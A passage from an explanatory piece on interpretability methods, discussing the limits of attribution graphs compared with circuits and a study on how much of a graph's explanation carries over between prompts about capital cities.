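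The researchers chose examples that showed something interesting, and they said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that the model sometimes works in these ways, but we can't infer from them how often it does, let alone how larger and newer models work.

An attribution graph is more explicitly approximate and context-relative than a circuit, since it applies to one prompt and includes a term for what it leaves out. But its narrowness comes partly from how it is built, not only from the question a researcher is asking. Its attention patterns are copied from the original model, so it can't show what caused them. In the sentence about Mary and John, a graph could show a head copying "Mary" to the output, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is most of what Wang and colleagues wanted to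 explain.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for several public models, so other researchers can now check such graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tests what carries over between prompts. It starts from graphs for two prompts about capital cities, runs the model on varied versions, and groups features that respond in similar ways. The simplified graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53, meaning only about half of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through features they included. Only part of the explanation carried over between prompts about different places, and which part seemed to depend on whether the features were in early or late layers. A graph for Dallas may therefore be partly reusable for another city, but researchers have to test each part before relying on it.
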